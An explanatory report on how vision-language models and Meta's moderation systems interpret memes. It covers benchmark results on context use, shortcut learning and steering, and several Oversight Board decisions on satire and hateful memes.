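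In one example, people posted the same meme about knowing the difference between a "stack" and a "heap" to a programming forum and a general one. In the programming forum, the words refer to two areas of a computer's memory, and the joke is about programming skills. In the general forum, the post's title mentions the poster's mother and clothes, and the heap is an untidy pile of laundry. Neither joke is offensive, but only the title and the forum show which one the poster is making.

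The test has four tasks. A model must decide whether the title explains the meme or the meme illustrates the title, judge whether the top comment agrees with the post and means what it says, explain how the title, meme and comment fit together, and state what the poster intended. Ten vision-language models took part. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all four tasks, and the researchers compared it with three groups of people:

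| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People unfamiliar with memes | Students | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation of title and meme | 83.2 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 95.3 |
| Comment's stance and sincerity | 71.3 | 78.6 | 82.3 | 92.7 |
| Explaining the connections | 66.9 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| Stating the poster's intent | 52.3 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The first two rows are percentages of correct answers, and the other two measure how similar an answer is to a reference. The annotators had an advantage, because people from the same group had written the references. The comparison with people unfamiliar with memes is fairer, although there were only ten of them, aged 35 to 62. They scored 2 points higher than the model on the relation between title and meme, and 21 points higher on intent. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

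Accuracy also varied by community. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified the relation between title and meme for 86% of posts in the two general forums, but for only 72% in the programmers' forum and 78% in a British forum. Smaller models showed the same pattern. These differences resemble the gaps in cultural knowledge that models have with memes from other countries, although every post here is in English.

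The post usually helped the models, unlike in M3. When the researchers deleted the title and text from posts in which the meme illustrates the title, two models' scores fell by 8 to 12 points on the last two tasks. Surprisingly, the scores fell less, by 5 to 8 points, when the researchers substituted the text of an unrelated post. The models may have been able to connect almost any title to the meme, and the scoring, which rewards overlapping words, may have given them some credit for it.

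Comments could mislead the models. Their statements of the poster's intent were much further from the reference when the top comment was sarcastic than when it was sincere. Only the direction of this result is safe to use, because the same models got far higher scores in that experiment than in the main test. Posts that attract sarcastic comments may also be harder to interpret even without the comments.

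### Missing context and misused context

A tool that wrongly flags the journalist's post may not have received her comment, or it may have ignored or misinterpreted it. These failures produce the same verdict but need different fixes.

If the comment is missing, the remedy is to supply it, since a classifier that receives only the image gives every post of the frog the same score, as with the dog in the burning room. How much this matters depends on how people use the image. Suppose they post the Klan-hood frog 100 times, and 60 of these posts break the rule. The classifier can remove them all and be wrong 40 times, or leave them all up and be wrong 60 times. In general, if $h$ is the share of an image's posts that break the rule, then

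$$\text{error rate} \ge \min(h,\ 1-h)$$

The limit is close to zero for an image that people almost always use in the same way, such as a terrorist group's recruitment poster, though the exceptions may include a journalist. It is highest, at 50%, for an image that people use equally often to attack and to condemn.

When a model has the context but misuses it, fixing the error takes a better model, better instructions or more training. One post in MemeReaCon shows a programmer baffled by code from the day before, and the top comment suggests checking the record "with Cursor". Cursor is an AI tool that writes code, so the joke is that programmers no longer know what is in their own programs. A model that received the comment described the tool as a way to track changes and missed the joke.

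The researchers sorted such failures into four types. Ignoring the post or the comments accounted for 42% of errors among the smaller vision-language models and 23% among the larger models that reason before answering. Another 33% of the larger models' errors came from starting with a correct interpretation and drifting away from it as the answer got longer, a larger share than among the smaller models. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they drifted more often.

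An operator can check whether a tool's model receives the comment posted with a meme and, if it does, swap that comment for another. If the model gives the same verdict for "This was in my replies this morning" and "Go back where you came from", it isn't using the comment.

The form of the context seems to matter too. Short background notes helped all thirteen models in the South Asian test by Dipto and colleagues, whereas the raw post raised the accuracy of only two out of eight in M3. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. But each note was written to supply what a reader needed, while a raw post often needs interpreting itself. For example, the M3 post "Can't come soon enough" could be about a holiday, but the labellers decided that with its meme it encouraged suicide. Using one step to extract the relevant facts from a thread and another to judge the meme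 might help, but neither benchmark tests this.

### What it would take to know the speaker

M3 and MemeReaCon test the effect of a post's words but not of who wrote them. The researchers removed usernames and other personal details to protect privacy. M3's software also deleted hashtags, mentions of other users and 4chan's links to earlier posts, so the data didn't show a model whom a post was answering. These benchmarks therefore can't measure how much information about the speaker would help a model. Measuring that would require the data the researchers removed.

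A platform already has much of this information. It can tell whether an account has sent the same frog meme to 30 strangers today, and whether a recipient follows the sender. Using such records to detect harassment is a fairly small intrusion, since they concern conduct on the platform. It is more intrusive to work out whether someone who jokes about Jews is Jewish, or whether someone who jokes about a wildfire lives nearby. The platform would have to ask or guess people's religion, ethnicity or location, and a wrong guess could lead it to treat self-mockery as a violation. Even if it guessed correctly, what users were allowed to post would depend on a profile they may not know exists.

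Stored profiles also create risks unrelated to moderation. Knowing which accounts supported the protests would have helped a tool interpret Pepe correctly in Hong Kong in 2019, but a government could have demanded the list of supporters, or a hacker could have stolen it.

A platform can intrude less on privacy by starting with the least personal context, such as the poster's comment and the message it replies to, and checking the account's history only if that isn't enough to decide. It can also ask posters what they meant before removing anything. This helps new users, who have no history to check, but harassers can lie. Someone who sends the frog to a journalist can add "Isn't this awful?", and a model that classifies every such comment as condemnation would let the harassment through.

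## Does a high test score show that a model understands memes?

A model that allows any post containing "Isn't this awful?" is using a shortcut, a feature that often accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For memes, the shortcut could be a group's name, a rude tone or a familiar image style. If most of the memes that mention Muslims in a training collection are hateful, a model can learn to flag every mention of Muslims, including a Muslim's joke about being hungry during Ramadan. The model can still score well if the test memes come from the same collection, because the shortcut works there too.

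A model could score fairly well at identifying hateful memes just by judging whether they are rude. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabelled 2,030 memes from Facebook's collection, marking rudeness and intolerance separately. A program that flagged every rude meme and passed every polite one would agree with the original "hateful" labels 80% of the time. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with no extra training for the task, also got 80% in the paper's test. We can't tell from that score alone whether it did more than judge the tone. It may well have, and people sometimes have to interpret a meme before they can tell that it is rude.

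According to *MARMOT* (2021), some entrants to the 2020 competition deliberately used a shortcut. They designed models to predict which of the organisers' categories a meme belonged to, such as harmless memes made by changing the picture in a hateful one. Memes on a real feed don't come in these categories.

### Trying a different collection

One way to look for shortcuts is to train a model on one collection of memes and test it on another. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* trained four classifiers to detect hate using PrideMM, a collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ movement, then tested them on Facebook's collection, where they got only 55 to 61% right. The three that also have scores for PrideMM's own test memes got 74 to 77% of those right.

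Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because a classifier trained on attacks against gay and transgender people has had little chance to learn about attacks against other groups.

In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) found that on unfamiliar collections of memes, classifiers that received only the words did about as well as those that also received the picture. The words accounted for 83% of the meme classifiers' decisions on average. The classifiers handled memes with changed words much better than memes with changed pictures.

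Relying on the words is sometimes reasonable, because they often contain the decisive detail. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* includes 3,289 memes, about half of them from Facebook's collection, for which GPT-5.5 identified a small change that would reverse the "hateful" label. In 85% of cases, the change involved only the words. These memes aren't typical, since the researchers wanted ones whose label depends on a small detail.

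In other collections, the shortcut is in the picture. *MemeLogos* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used MemeMind, a collection of harmful and harmless memes. A classifier built on CLIP that received only the image got 80.3% right, while one that received the image and a transcript got 80.8%. CLIP can read some of the words printed in an image, so the first classifier had some access to the text. Still, it probably learned what harmful memes in this collection tend to look like, which may be of little use on other collections.

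Benign confounders are more informative because they change only one part of a hateful meme. *Labels or Input?* (2025) adds 2,479 of these harmless variants to Facebook's collection, for example by replacing a hateful caption with a neutral one. If a model still flags the meme with the neutral caption, it is probably reacting to the picture.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model's explanations can also suggest that it is using a shortcut. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, published in August, asked four vision-language models to classify 500 memes from Facebook's collection and justify each answer. They then read the justifications and described five kinds of failure:

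- Flagging a single word. Two models flagged a harmless meme because it contained the word "Jewish". One of them claimed that the text was derogatory, which it wasn't.
- Missing what the meme implies. The models dismissed a meme mocking a child with cancer as an ordinary joke.
- Missing irony. A meme put the words "family trip in Mexico" on a photo of a distressed immigrant family at the border. Two models took the caption literally and found nothing wrong.
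- Depending on the prompt. One model recognised Nazi soldiers in a Holocaust joke and flagged it. After the researchers added three labelled examples to the prompt, it described the same picture as an old photo of people doing nothing hateful.
- Giving the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme, but it objected to a harmless phrase from the template and ignored the phrase that made the meme racist. Another model supported a correct verdict by quoting words that weren't in the meme.

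A model can correctly flag a harmful meme but give a harmless phrase as the reason, and an accuracy score counts this as a success. A moderator who relied on the model's explanation would tell the user that the phrase was the problem, and the user could delete it and post the meme again.

The study doesn't count how often each failure occurred, so it can't show how much of the models' accuracy came from bad reasoning. A model's explanation also isn't a reliable record of how it reached its verdict. The models are old and small by the standards of 2026, and include Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The basic prompt asked for "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining either, and its sample answer was "non-hateful", which may have made the models more likely to give that answer. The best model, GPT-4o mini, found 51% of the hateful memes with this prompt and 57% with the three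 examples.

### One joke, ten groups

In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made a test in which the usual shortcuts should fail. Four researchers spent about a month studying memes on several platforms, wrote a 40-page guide and collected around 800 candidate designs. They kept 500 that all four agreed would work for any of ten groups: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants and disabled people. They made ten versions of each meme, changing only the group, for a total of 5,000 memes.

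The memes use 25 rhetorical devices, including visual metaphors, insincere sympathy and distorted lettering. Some, such as counterspeech, are harmless. The design lets researchers separate the effect of the device from that of the group. If a model catches an attack on one group and misses the same attack on another, the group must have made the difference.

Each model received the meme, a transcript of its words and a definition of hate much like Facebook's. The test set has 3,000 hateful memes and 1,500 harmless ones. These are the results for some of the models, with their scores on Facebook's test set for comparison:

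| Model | Accuracy, Facebook | Macro-F1, Facebook | Accuracy, FBHM | Macro-F1, FBHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74.2% | 73.6 | 58.4% | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2% | 70.0 | 56.6% | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 68.6% | 68.3 | 54.8% | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Facebook's memes | 74.8% | 74.1 | 54.8% | 45.5 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 8,500 memes from Facebook's collection raised its macro-F1 on that collection by almost 6 points but did not improve its score on FBHM. What the model learned helped only with memes of the same kind.

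The accuracy figures need a baseline. A program that always answers "hateful" would get 3,000 of the 4,500 memes right, or 67%, which is better than every model in the table. Its precision on the hateful class would be 2/3 and its recall 1, so its F1 for that class would be

$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

Its F1 for the harmless class would be 0 because it never labels a meme harmless. Its macro-F1 would then be only 40, lower than any model's score in the table.

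A model's accuracy and macro-F1, along with the number of memes in each class, are enough to work out what share of each class it flagged. GPT-5-mini flagged about 74% of the hateful memes and 73% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B flagged about 72% of the hateful memes and 80% of the harmless ones, which is worse than guessing, because guessing would flag the same share of both.

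A model can do worse than guessing only if the features it uses tend to suggest the wrong answer. They often do in FBHM, where many of the harmless memes contain words that usually accompany hate and many of the hateful ones look friendly. Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately chose devices that current models handled badly. The results are therefore strong evidence that these models rely on surface features, but they don't show how often the models would misjudge ordinary memes.

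### Which memes the models got wrong

The most common misses were hateful memes whose wording is the opposite of their meaning. Some appear to defend a group, and others express sympathy in a way that degrades the people it is supposedly for. The models tended to classify these memes by their positive wording.

Distorted lettering caused the most wrong flags. In these harmless memes, models could often read the name of the group but not the friendly words around it. Counterspeech was another frequent problem, because a meme that criticises people who hate immigrants contains both "hate" and "immigrants". Qwen3-VL-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini all made the same errors. Even with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B got only 25% right on the devices that cover counterspeech and other harmless contrasts.

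Some of these memes are hard for people too. A researcher reviewed 200 verdicts from an improved version of Qwen3-VL-8B and rated 21 of the 50 wrongly flagged memes as hard for a person to judge, compared with 4 of the 50 correctly flagged ones.

The same four people made the test's memes and decided which were hateful, so a low score partly measures disagreement with them. Two of them labelled the 500 basic memes independently and mostly agreed, and the researcher who reviewed the 200 verdicts accepted 188 of the labels. One disputed meme was labelled hateful, but the reviewer thought it was criticising institutions for neglecting a group.

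The ten versions of a meme also aren't ten independent tests. If a model always classified all ten the same way, the 4,500 test memes would provide no more information than 450, and the margin of error for an accuracy of 58% would be about 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.4. A joke that works for any of ten groups can't depend much on a stereotype about one of them, so FBHM leaves out many of the attacks that require the most background knowledge.

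Finally, Bhaskar and colleagues tested only small models. The open ones had 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI were "mini" versions.

### Missing skill or a different standard?

A model can fail FBHM because it doesn't understand the memes, or because it understands them but applies a different idea of what is hateful. Bhaskar and colleagues' attempt to improve the models gives some evidence about which reason applies.

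They set aside 500 further memes, made from 50 designs that don't appear in the test, and used them to steer the models. As a model processes a meme, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. Steering adds a correction to that list and leaves the model's own weights as they were. If $h_l$ is the original list at layer $l$, the new one is

$$h_l' = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Training sets the correction $v_l$ and its strength $\alpha_l$ for each layer, and $c$ adjusts the overall strength afterwards. The training is meant to make the model answer as it would with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, and to make it give the right label.

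Steering raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 on FBHM from 46 to 73. The share of hateful memes it flagged rose from about 71% to 83%, while the share of harmless memes it flagged fell from about 78% to 38%. Flagging memes more or less readily overall would have moved both shares in the same direction, so steering must have helped the model distinguish hateful memes from harmless ones. Its score on Facebook's collection rose slightly.

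The correction is the same for every meme and consists of about 131,000 numbers, in a model with 8 billion parameters, so it has little room for new facts about groups, symbols or templates. The model probably already had much of the information it needed, and steering changed how it used that information. This fits the idea that part of the gap came from applying the wrong standard.

The model may instead have learned a new shortcut, that memes built in certain ways are harmless in FBHM. The 500 training memes came from the same four researchers as the test memes and used the same kinds of device. A stricter test would leave some devices out of the training memes and check whether the model still improved on test memes that used them.

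The other methods don't settle the question. Fine-tuning on the same 500 memes raised macro-F1 by less than a point, and putting 32 of them in the prompt raised it by less than 3. The prompt with examples scored only 49, so imitating it can't explain steering's score of 73. Most of the gain must have come from training on the correct labels. Steering worked less well on two other open models, Pixtral and InternVL3.5, which scored 58 and 52.

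Bhaskar and colleagues argue that their best steered model combines pictures and words. They covered parts of 200 memes, one at a time, to see whether its verdict changed. For 42 of the 50 hateful memes that it had correctly flagged, covering any one part didn't change the verdict. They interpret this to mean that the model judges the meme as a whole. However, the same was true of 31 of the 50 harmless memes that it had wrongly flagged. A model that called everything hateful would never change its verdict, so a stable verdict isn't evidence of understanding.

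Gu and colleagues provide better evidence that models can lack a standard rather than a skill. They used a larger model to turn MemeMind's training memes, which come with written reasoning, into 2,541 general rules. One of these is that humour which makes non-consensual sexual behaviour seem normal is harmful. Their system, MemeLogos, then judges a new meme in four steps:

1. The model interprets the meme without any rules.
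2. It names the meme's main cue, rhetorical device, target and likely effect.
3. Software uses these to find three rules under which similar memes are harmful and three under which they are harmless.
4. The model compares its interpretation with the rules and decides which of them apply.

With this procedure and no further training, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on MemeMind rose from 73.2% to 87.0%. The same rules also helped on PrideMM, which other researchers had collected and labelled. Accuracy there rose from 64.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.1% of the best classifier trained on PrideMM. Shortcuts specific to MemeMind would be unlikely to help that much on another collection.

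The rules weren't enough without a method for applying them, though. When Gu and colleagues gave the model the rules but left out the step-by-step comparison, its accuracy on MemeMind fell to 64.6%, lower than with no rules.

Facebook's "hateful" label is a narrow standard. Herrmann and colleagues found that it covers over 90% of the memes they considered racist or intolerant of a religion, but only 35% of those that attack political opponents as illegitimate or call for getting rid of them. A model that flags the other 65% loses points even if it has understood them. A platform that wants to remove such political memes therefore can't tell from a score on this collection how well the model would do it.

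### How the strongest tested models do

FBHM included no large models, but a few other tests from 2026 did. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* compared four of them on the 354 test memes of HarMeme, the collection about COVID-19:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 0.52 |
| MemePIVOT, a small classifier trained on HarMeme | 88.0% | 0.93 |

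The large models answered only 0 or 1, so their AUROC is the average of the share of harmful memes they flagged and the share of harmless memes they did not flag. Kimi K2.6 scored barely better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only a little better.

MemePIVOT's higher score on HarMeme doesn't show that it understands memes better than Claude Opus 4.6. MemePIVOT had learned from thousands of HarMeme's own labels, while the large models got a prompt that defined harmful content as content that causes or could cause harm. That definition gives little help in deciding whether a crude joke about a politician's handling of the pandemic counts as harmful. MemePIVOT was also among the classifiers that did badly when moved from PrideMM to Facebook's memes, with an accuracy of 61%.

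GPT-5.5 classified 77.9% of the memes in MemeMind correctly without extra training. Of the memes it flagged, 87% were harmful (its precision), but it found only 57% of the harmful ones (its recall). Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus flagged fewer memes, with a precision of 92% and a recall of 51%. On FBHM, GPT-5-mini made the opposite error and flagged most of the harmless memes.

On the memes from Facebook's collection, GPT-5.1's errors were more balanced. It missed 17% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the "hateful" labels, had a similar accuracy of 77%, but it missed 58% and wrongly flagged only 4%. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. When Herrmann and colleagues also trained the smaller model on their labels for rudeness and intolerance, its accuracy rose to 82%, slightly above that of GPT-5.1.

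None of these tests includes the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and there may be no published results for them on memes yet. These models could be much better at detecting irony and recognising counterspeech. Checking this would require giving them a clear rule and testing them on controlled variants like those in FBHM, because a higher score on Facebook's collection could still come from shortcuts.

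## What do disputed decisions about real memes show?

In the tests described so far, researchers chose and labelled the memes. On a platform, reviewers work under the company's own rules, users can appeal, and the company seldom explains a decision in public. The best public record of such decisions comes from the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews what Meta removes or leaves up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its recommendations.

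In its longer decisions, the Oversight Board describes the post, what Meta's software and reviewers did with it, and how the Board's members argued. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that its short summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case.

### Satire that Meta took for hate

In the "two buttons" template, a sweating cartoon character has to choose between two red buttons. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." The two claims contradict each other, because saying the Armenians deserved the genocide implies that it happened.

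The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme*, a decision from May 2021, describes how Facebook moderated the post. Someone in Sri Lanka reported it, and two moderators reviewed it soon afterwards. One thought it broke the rule against hate speech, the other the rule against cruel and insensitive posts. Facebook removed the meme under the second rule. When the person who posted it appealed, Facebook decided that hate speech was the right reason, but didn't tell them.

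Facebook argued that the second button called Armenians criminals because of their ethnicity, and that the sweating character might be condemning or embracing the two statements. The drawing alone allows both interpretations, but a majority of the Board relied on how people commonly use the template, which is to expose a contradiction rather than to recommend one of the buttons. The flag shows that the contradiction is the Turkish government's, and the "thinking face" emoji posted with the meme suggests sarcasm. The majority therefore treated the meme as counterspeech and ordered Facebook to restore it. A minority thought the user's intent wasn't clear enough.

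The surrounding conversation wouldn't have helped much. The meme was a reply to a picture of a person in a niqab, on a page that discusses religion from a secular point of view. A model that received this thread but didn't recognize the template might have been more likely to classify the meme as an attack on a religious or ethnic group.

The rules were also confusing. Facebook had dropped a general exception for humour but kept a narrower one for satire, which it left out of its public rules. Meta's notice about the case, *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2021), stated that the company didn't allow hate speech "even in the context of satire". A user who had studied the rules wouldn't have known to claim the exception. Meta later published the exception and, according to its *Adding Context to User Appeals*, promised to let people state in an appeal that an exception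 covers their post.

Meta continued to remove satire by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerns a meme that mocked Kamala Harris and Tim Walz as the pair from the film *Dumb and Dumber*. Its *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns an invented X thread in which Musk reacts to an offensive post. Meta reversed both removals only after the Board asked about them.

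### One wrong entry, at least 215 removals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Colombian user posted a cartoon that imitates the crest of the national police. It shows three officers kicking and beating someone who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil. The text names the police and adds "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". A viewer has to combine the crest, the scene and the slogan to recognise the accusation of police brutality.

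Meta deleted the cartoon 16 months later. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that a reviewer had mistakenly added the same image to a bank of material from criminal organisations, and that Meta's software then removed the copies it found. This copy had three views, and nobody had reported it.

The software matched the image correctly, so people made the original mistake. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so if that safeguard was working, two people misjudged the cartoon.

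Users appealed against 215 of the removals and won 210 times, so reviewers got 2.3% of these appeals wrong. If two people made mistakes independently at that rate, they would both be wrong about 1 harmless image in 1,850, so about 54 of every 100,000 harmless images proposed for a bank would still get in. The real figure could be higher, because a reviewer who knows that a colleague has proposed an image may not judge it independently.

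The user whose case reached the Board was among the few who lost an appeal. On appeal, Meta dropped the claim about criminal organisations and decided instead that the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. It later admitted that both reasons were wrong.

Meta's software alerted an engineering team because of the number of removals and successful appeals, but a month later the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board selected the case. It then reversed the remaining removals and any penalties on the accounts.

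The Board ruled that the cartoon broke no rule and asked Meta to review any banked image that users often appeal successfully. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but refused to let the Board publish it, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of the system.

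### Hateful memes that stayed up

In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in blue, pink and white stripes, the colours of the transgender flag. The Polish text read "New technology. Curtains that hang themselves" and, above that, "spring cleaning" with a heart. The same words on a picture of beige curtains would be a joke about housework, but with the flag's colours they celebrate the suicides of transgender people. The user's profile included the sentence "I am a transphobe".

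Eleven people reported the post a total of 12 times. According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, published in January 2024, Meta's software closed 10 of the reports. It gave the first hate speech report low scores for severity and popularity and treated later ones as duplicates. The two reports that reached a person were about suicide rather than hate speech, and both times the reviewer left the post up. Three users then appealed. A person reviewed one appeal and again found no violation, and the software closed the other two.

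Treating reports as duplicates saves reviewers from judging the same post repeatedly. But, like a hash bank, it gives a single early decision a lot of weight. In this case, the software's low score for one report also settled the hate speech reports that followed.

Meta said the human decisions fitted "a strict application of our internal guidelines". Under those guidelines, an attack on a flag counted as an attack on a concept, which Meta allows, and not on people. After the Board selected the case, Meta reasoned that a concept can't hang itself, so the target had to be transgender people. It removed the post and disabled the account, which had several earlier violations.

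The decision therefore doesn't show whether the reviewers missed the joke or understood it and applied a bad guideline. The Board found that the post broke Meta's rules as they were already written, and it asked Meta to make clear to reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people.

A meme denying the Holocaust required much less interpretation. It shows Squidward, from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". These "facts" dispute the number of Jews the Nazis murdered and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz. A reviewer who knows some history can identify the meme as denial from the words alone.

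Users reported the meme six times after it appeared on Instagram in September 2020. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes how Meta's software handled four of the reports. It either found no violation or closed the report under a policy from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Meta had fewer reviewers. People handled the other two and left the meme up both times.

One of the human reviews was on 7 October 2020, five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta believes that the old rules allowed the meme. The Board disagrees, because those rules already banned mocking the victims of hate crimes. Meta accepts that the other review, in May 2023, was wrong. The user who had reported the meme appealed, but the software closed the appeal under the pandemic policy, which was still in force after more than three years.

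After Meta removed the meme, the person who posted it claimed to be a comedian parodying the far right. The Board found none of the exaggeration typical of satire, and noted that the poster had answered critics in the comments by insisting that the meme's claims were "real history". The context of a post can therefore help disprove an excuse as well as support one.

The curtain and Squidward posts together drew 22 reports and appeals. Human reviewers looked at five of these and left the post up each time. Sending more to reviewers might have helped, but these five decisions give little reason to expect that.

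The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* shows even less. The cartoon celebrated the violent removal of Serbs from the Croatian town of Knin, but viewers could recognise this only if they connected it with Operation Storm, a Croatian military offensive in 1995. Meta left the cartoon up after many reviews, and nobody sent it to the company's specialist teams before the case reached the Board.

By contrast, no reviewer saw two AI-generated images from the 2024 anti-migrant riots in the United Kingdom. One shows a giant in a Union flag T-shirt chasing Muslim men, with the time and place of a protest printed over it. The other shows four Muslim men running after a crying toddler outside Parliament, with the caption "wake up". The Independent's *Oversight Board to examine Facebook posts about summer riots* reports that Meta's automated tools assessed both images and left them up. The Oversight Board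 overturned those decisions in April 2025. The timing of the posts mattered because, during a riot, a picture of a chase with the time and place of a protest on it is also an invitation to join in.

### When the rule is the problem

Meta reversed its decisions on the police cartoon, the curtains and Squidward after the Board selected those cases. But it defended its decisions on the two Facebook posts covered by the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). Both posts appeared before the European Parliament elections of June 2024.

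One disputed decision was about a meme on the official page of Confederation, a far-right Polish political alliance. It shows Prime Minister Donald Tusk looking through a peephole while a Black man walks up behind him. In the text, Confederation asks whether the viewer voted for Tusk's party and announces the arrival of a "murzyn", a Polish term for a Black person, from the EU's migration pact. The meme had about 170,000 views, and ten people reported it. Meta left it up because "murzyn" wasn't on its list of slurs.

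Meta considered adding the word to its slur list in 2023 but decided not to, because people had historically used it neutrally and because it resembles other words, which could lead to wrongful removals. The majority of the Board noted that the main Polish dictionaries now recognise the term as offensive, and that the Polish Language Council advised against its public use in 2020. It ruled that Meta should take the meme down and add the word to the list. Without the word, the meme would have been allowed. A minority thought there wasn't enough evidence that the word inherently creates an atmosphere of exclusion, which is part of Meta's definition of a slur.

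The other post is an AI-generated image of a blonde woman holding up her hand, with German text telling people to stay away because the country needs no more "gang rape specialists". Meta bans the claim that most immigrants are rapists but allows the claim that some are. If it is unclear whether a post refers to more than half of a group, reviewers must leave it up. The majority of the Board considered the text an obvious generalisation and wanted to reverse this default, so that people who meant "some immigrants" would have to write that. The minority objected that this would put an undue burden on users.

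Meta's systems didn't prioritise the reports about either post for review, and nobody told the users who had sent those reports that this had happened. But a reviewer or a vision-language model that correctly followed Meta's list and its default would have left both posts up anyway, so interpreting the memes better wouldn't have changed either outcome.

### Sorting the errors

The table lists the errors at each point separately, with the year of the Board's decision. A dash means the published account identifies no error of that kind.

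| Meme | Layer that decided the meaning | Errors by machines | Errors by people | Unclear or faulty rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons (2021), satire removed | Template and outside reference | – | Two moderators gave different reasons, and the appeal failed | Satire exception unpublished |
| Police cartoon (2022), satire removed | Combination and political setting | Repeated the mistake on other copies | Banked a harmless image, rejected the user's appeal, left an alert unresolved | – |
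| Curtains (2024), left up | Combination, supported by the user's profile | Closed 10 of 12 reports and 2 of 3 appeals | Three reviews found no violation | Guidelines treated a flag as a concept |
| Squidward (2024), left up | Printed words and historical knowledge | Cleared or closed 4 of 6 reports, closed the appeal | The 2023 review was wrong, and the 2020 one is disputed | No explicit ban on Holocaust denial until October 2020 |
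| UK riot images (2025), left up | Date and setting | Found no violation | – | – |
| Tusk at the peephole (2025), left up | One word and its current meaning | Didn't prioritise the reports | – | Word missing from the slur list |
| "Gang rape specialists" (2025), left up | Whether the words refer to most immigrants | Didn't prioritise the report | – | Unclear generalisations allowed |

Few of the machine errors resemble those in the benchmarks. Meta's software judged the content of the UK images and, for at least one report, the Squidward meme. In the other cases, it copied a human decision or decided which reports a person should see. A model much better at interpreting memes would help with those tasks only if Meta used it to choose which reports to review or to check images before banking them.

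The table can't show whether machines or people make more mistakes, because the Board doesn't choose cases at random. It chose the Squidward case, for example, to examine why such memes escape removal. Its summary decisions include only cases in which Meta has already admitted an error. If reviewers judged a million memes and were right 99% of the time, they would still make 10,000 mistakes, more than enough to fill the Board's schedule for years. If they were right only 80% of the time, the published decisions might look much the same.

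Meta has published little that would fill this gap. In the Squidward case, it couldn't tell the Board how accurately it removes Holocaust denial, partly because reviewers label such posts only as "hate speech". The same problem came up in the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. The image shows the two laughing together, and its caption blames Jews for enabling every evil force on the planet. Meta left the post up until the Board asked about it. It's unclear from the decision whether software or a person had cleared the post, so the case can't go in the table.

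That decision also reports that Meta now relies more on users' reports, and less on its own searches, to find many kinds of hateful content. Meta had built the first version of a system to measure how accurately it enforces its rules and how effective its reviewers are, but had not yet shared the data with the Board. The more Meta relies on users' reports, the more it matters how its software handles them, and that software closed 10 of the 12 reports about the curtains.

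### What the Board had that reviewers lacked

Meta's own staff corrected several of these mistakes before the Board ruled. They had an advantage over the original reviewers, because the Board's selection of a case is a strong hint that the decision may be wrong. But the corrections still suggest that Meta already employed people who could judge the posts correctly, and that the posts hadn't reached them or hadn't received enough attention.

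The Board also had far more time than the two moderators, who decided on the day the "two buttons" meme appeared. The Board spent about 11 weeks on the case and received 23 public comments, one of which gave the interpretation that the majority adopted. It doubted that moderators had enough time and support to assess satire. It recommended letting them consult Facebook's local teams about a meme's cultural background, and encouraging them to escalate a meme when they weren't sure whether it was satirical.

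Outside experts also helped. In the curtain case, linguists explained that "spring cleaning" can also mean getting rid of unwanted people. In the Squidward case, the Board commissioned a study of Holocaust denial on Meta's platforms, which found the same character in several kinds of antisemitic meme. Expertise probably mattered less for the curtain joke, since most Polish speakers could work out the pun. The guideline about flags is a better explanation for that mistake.

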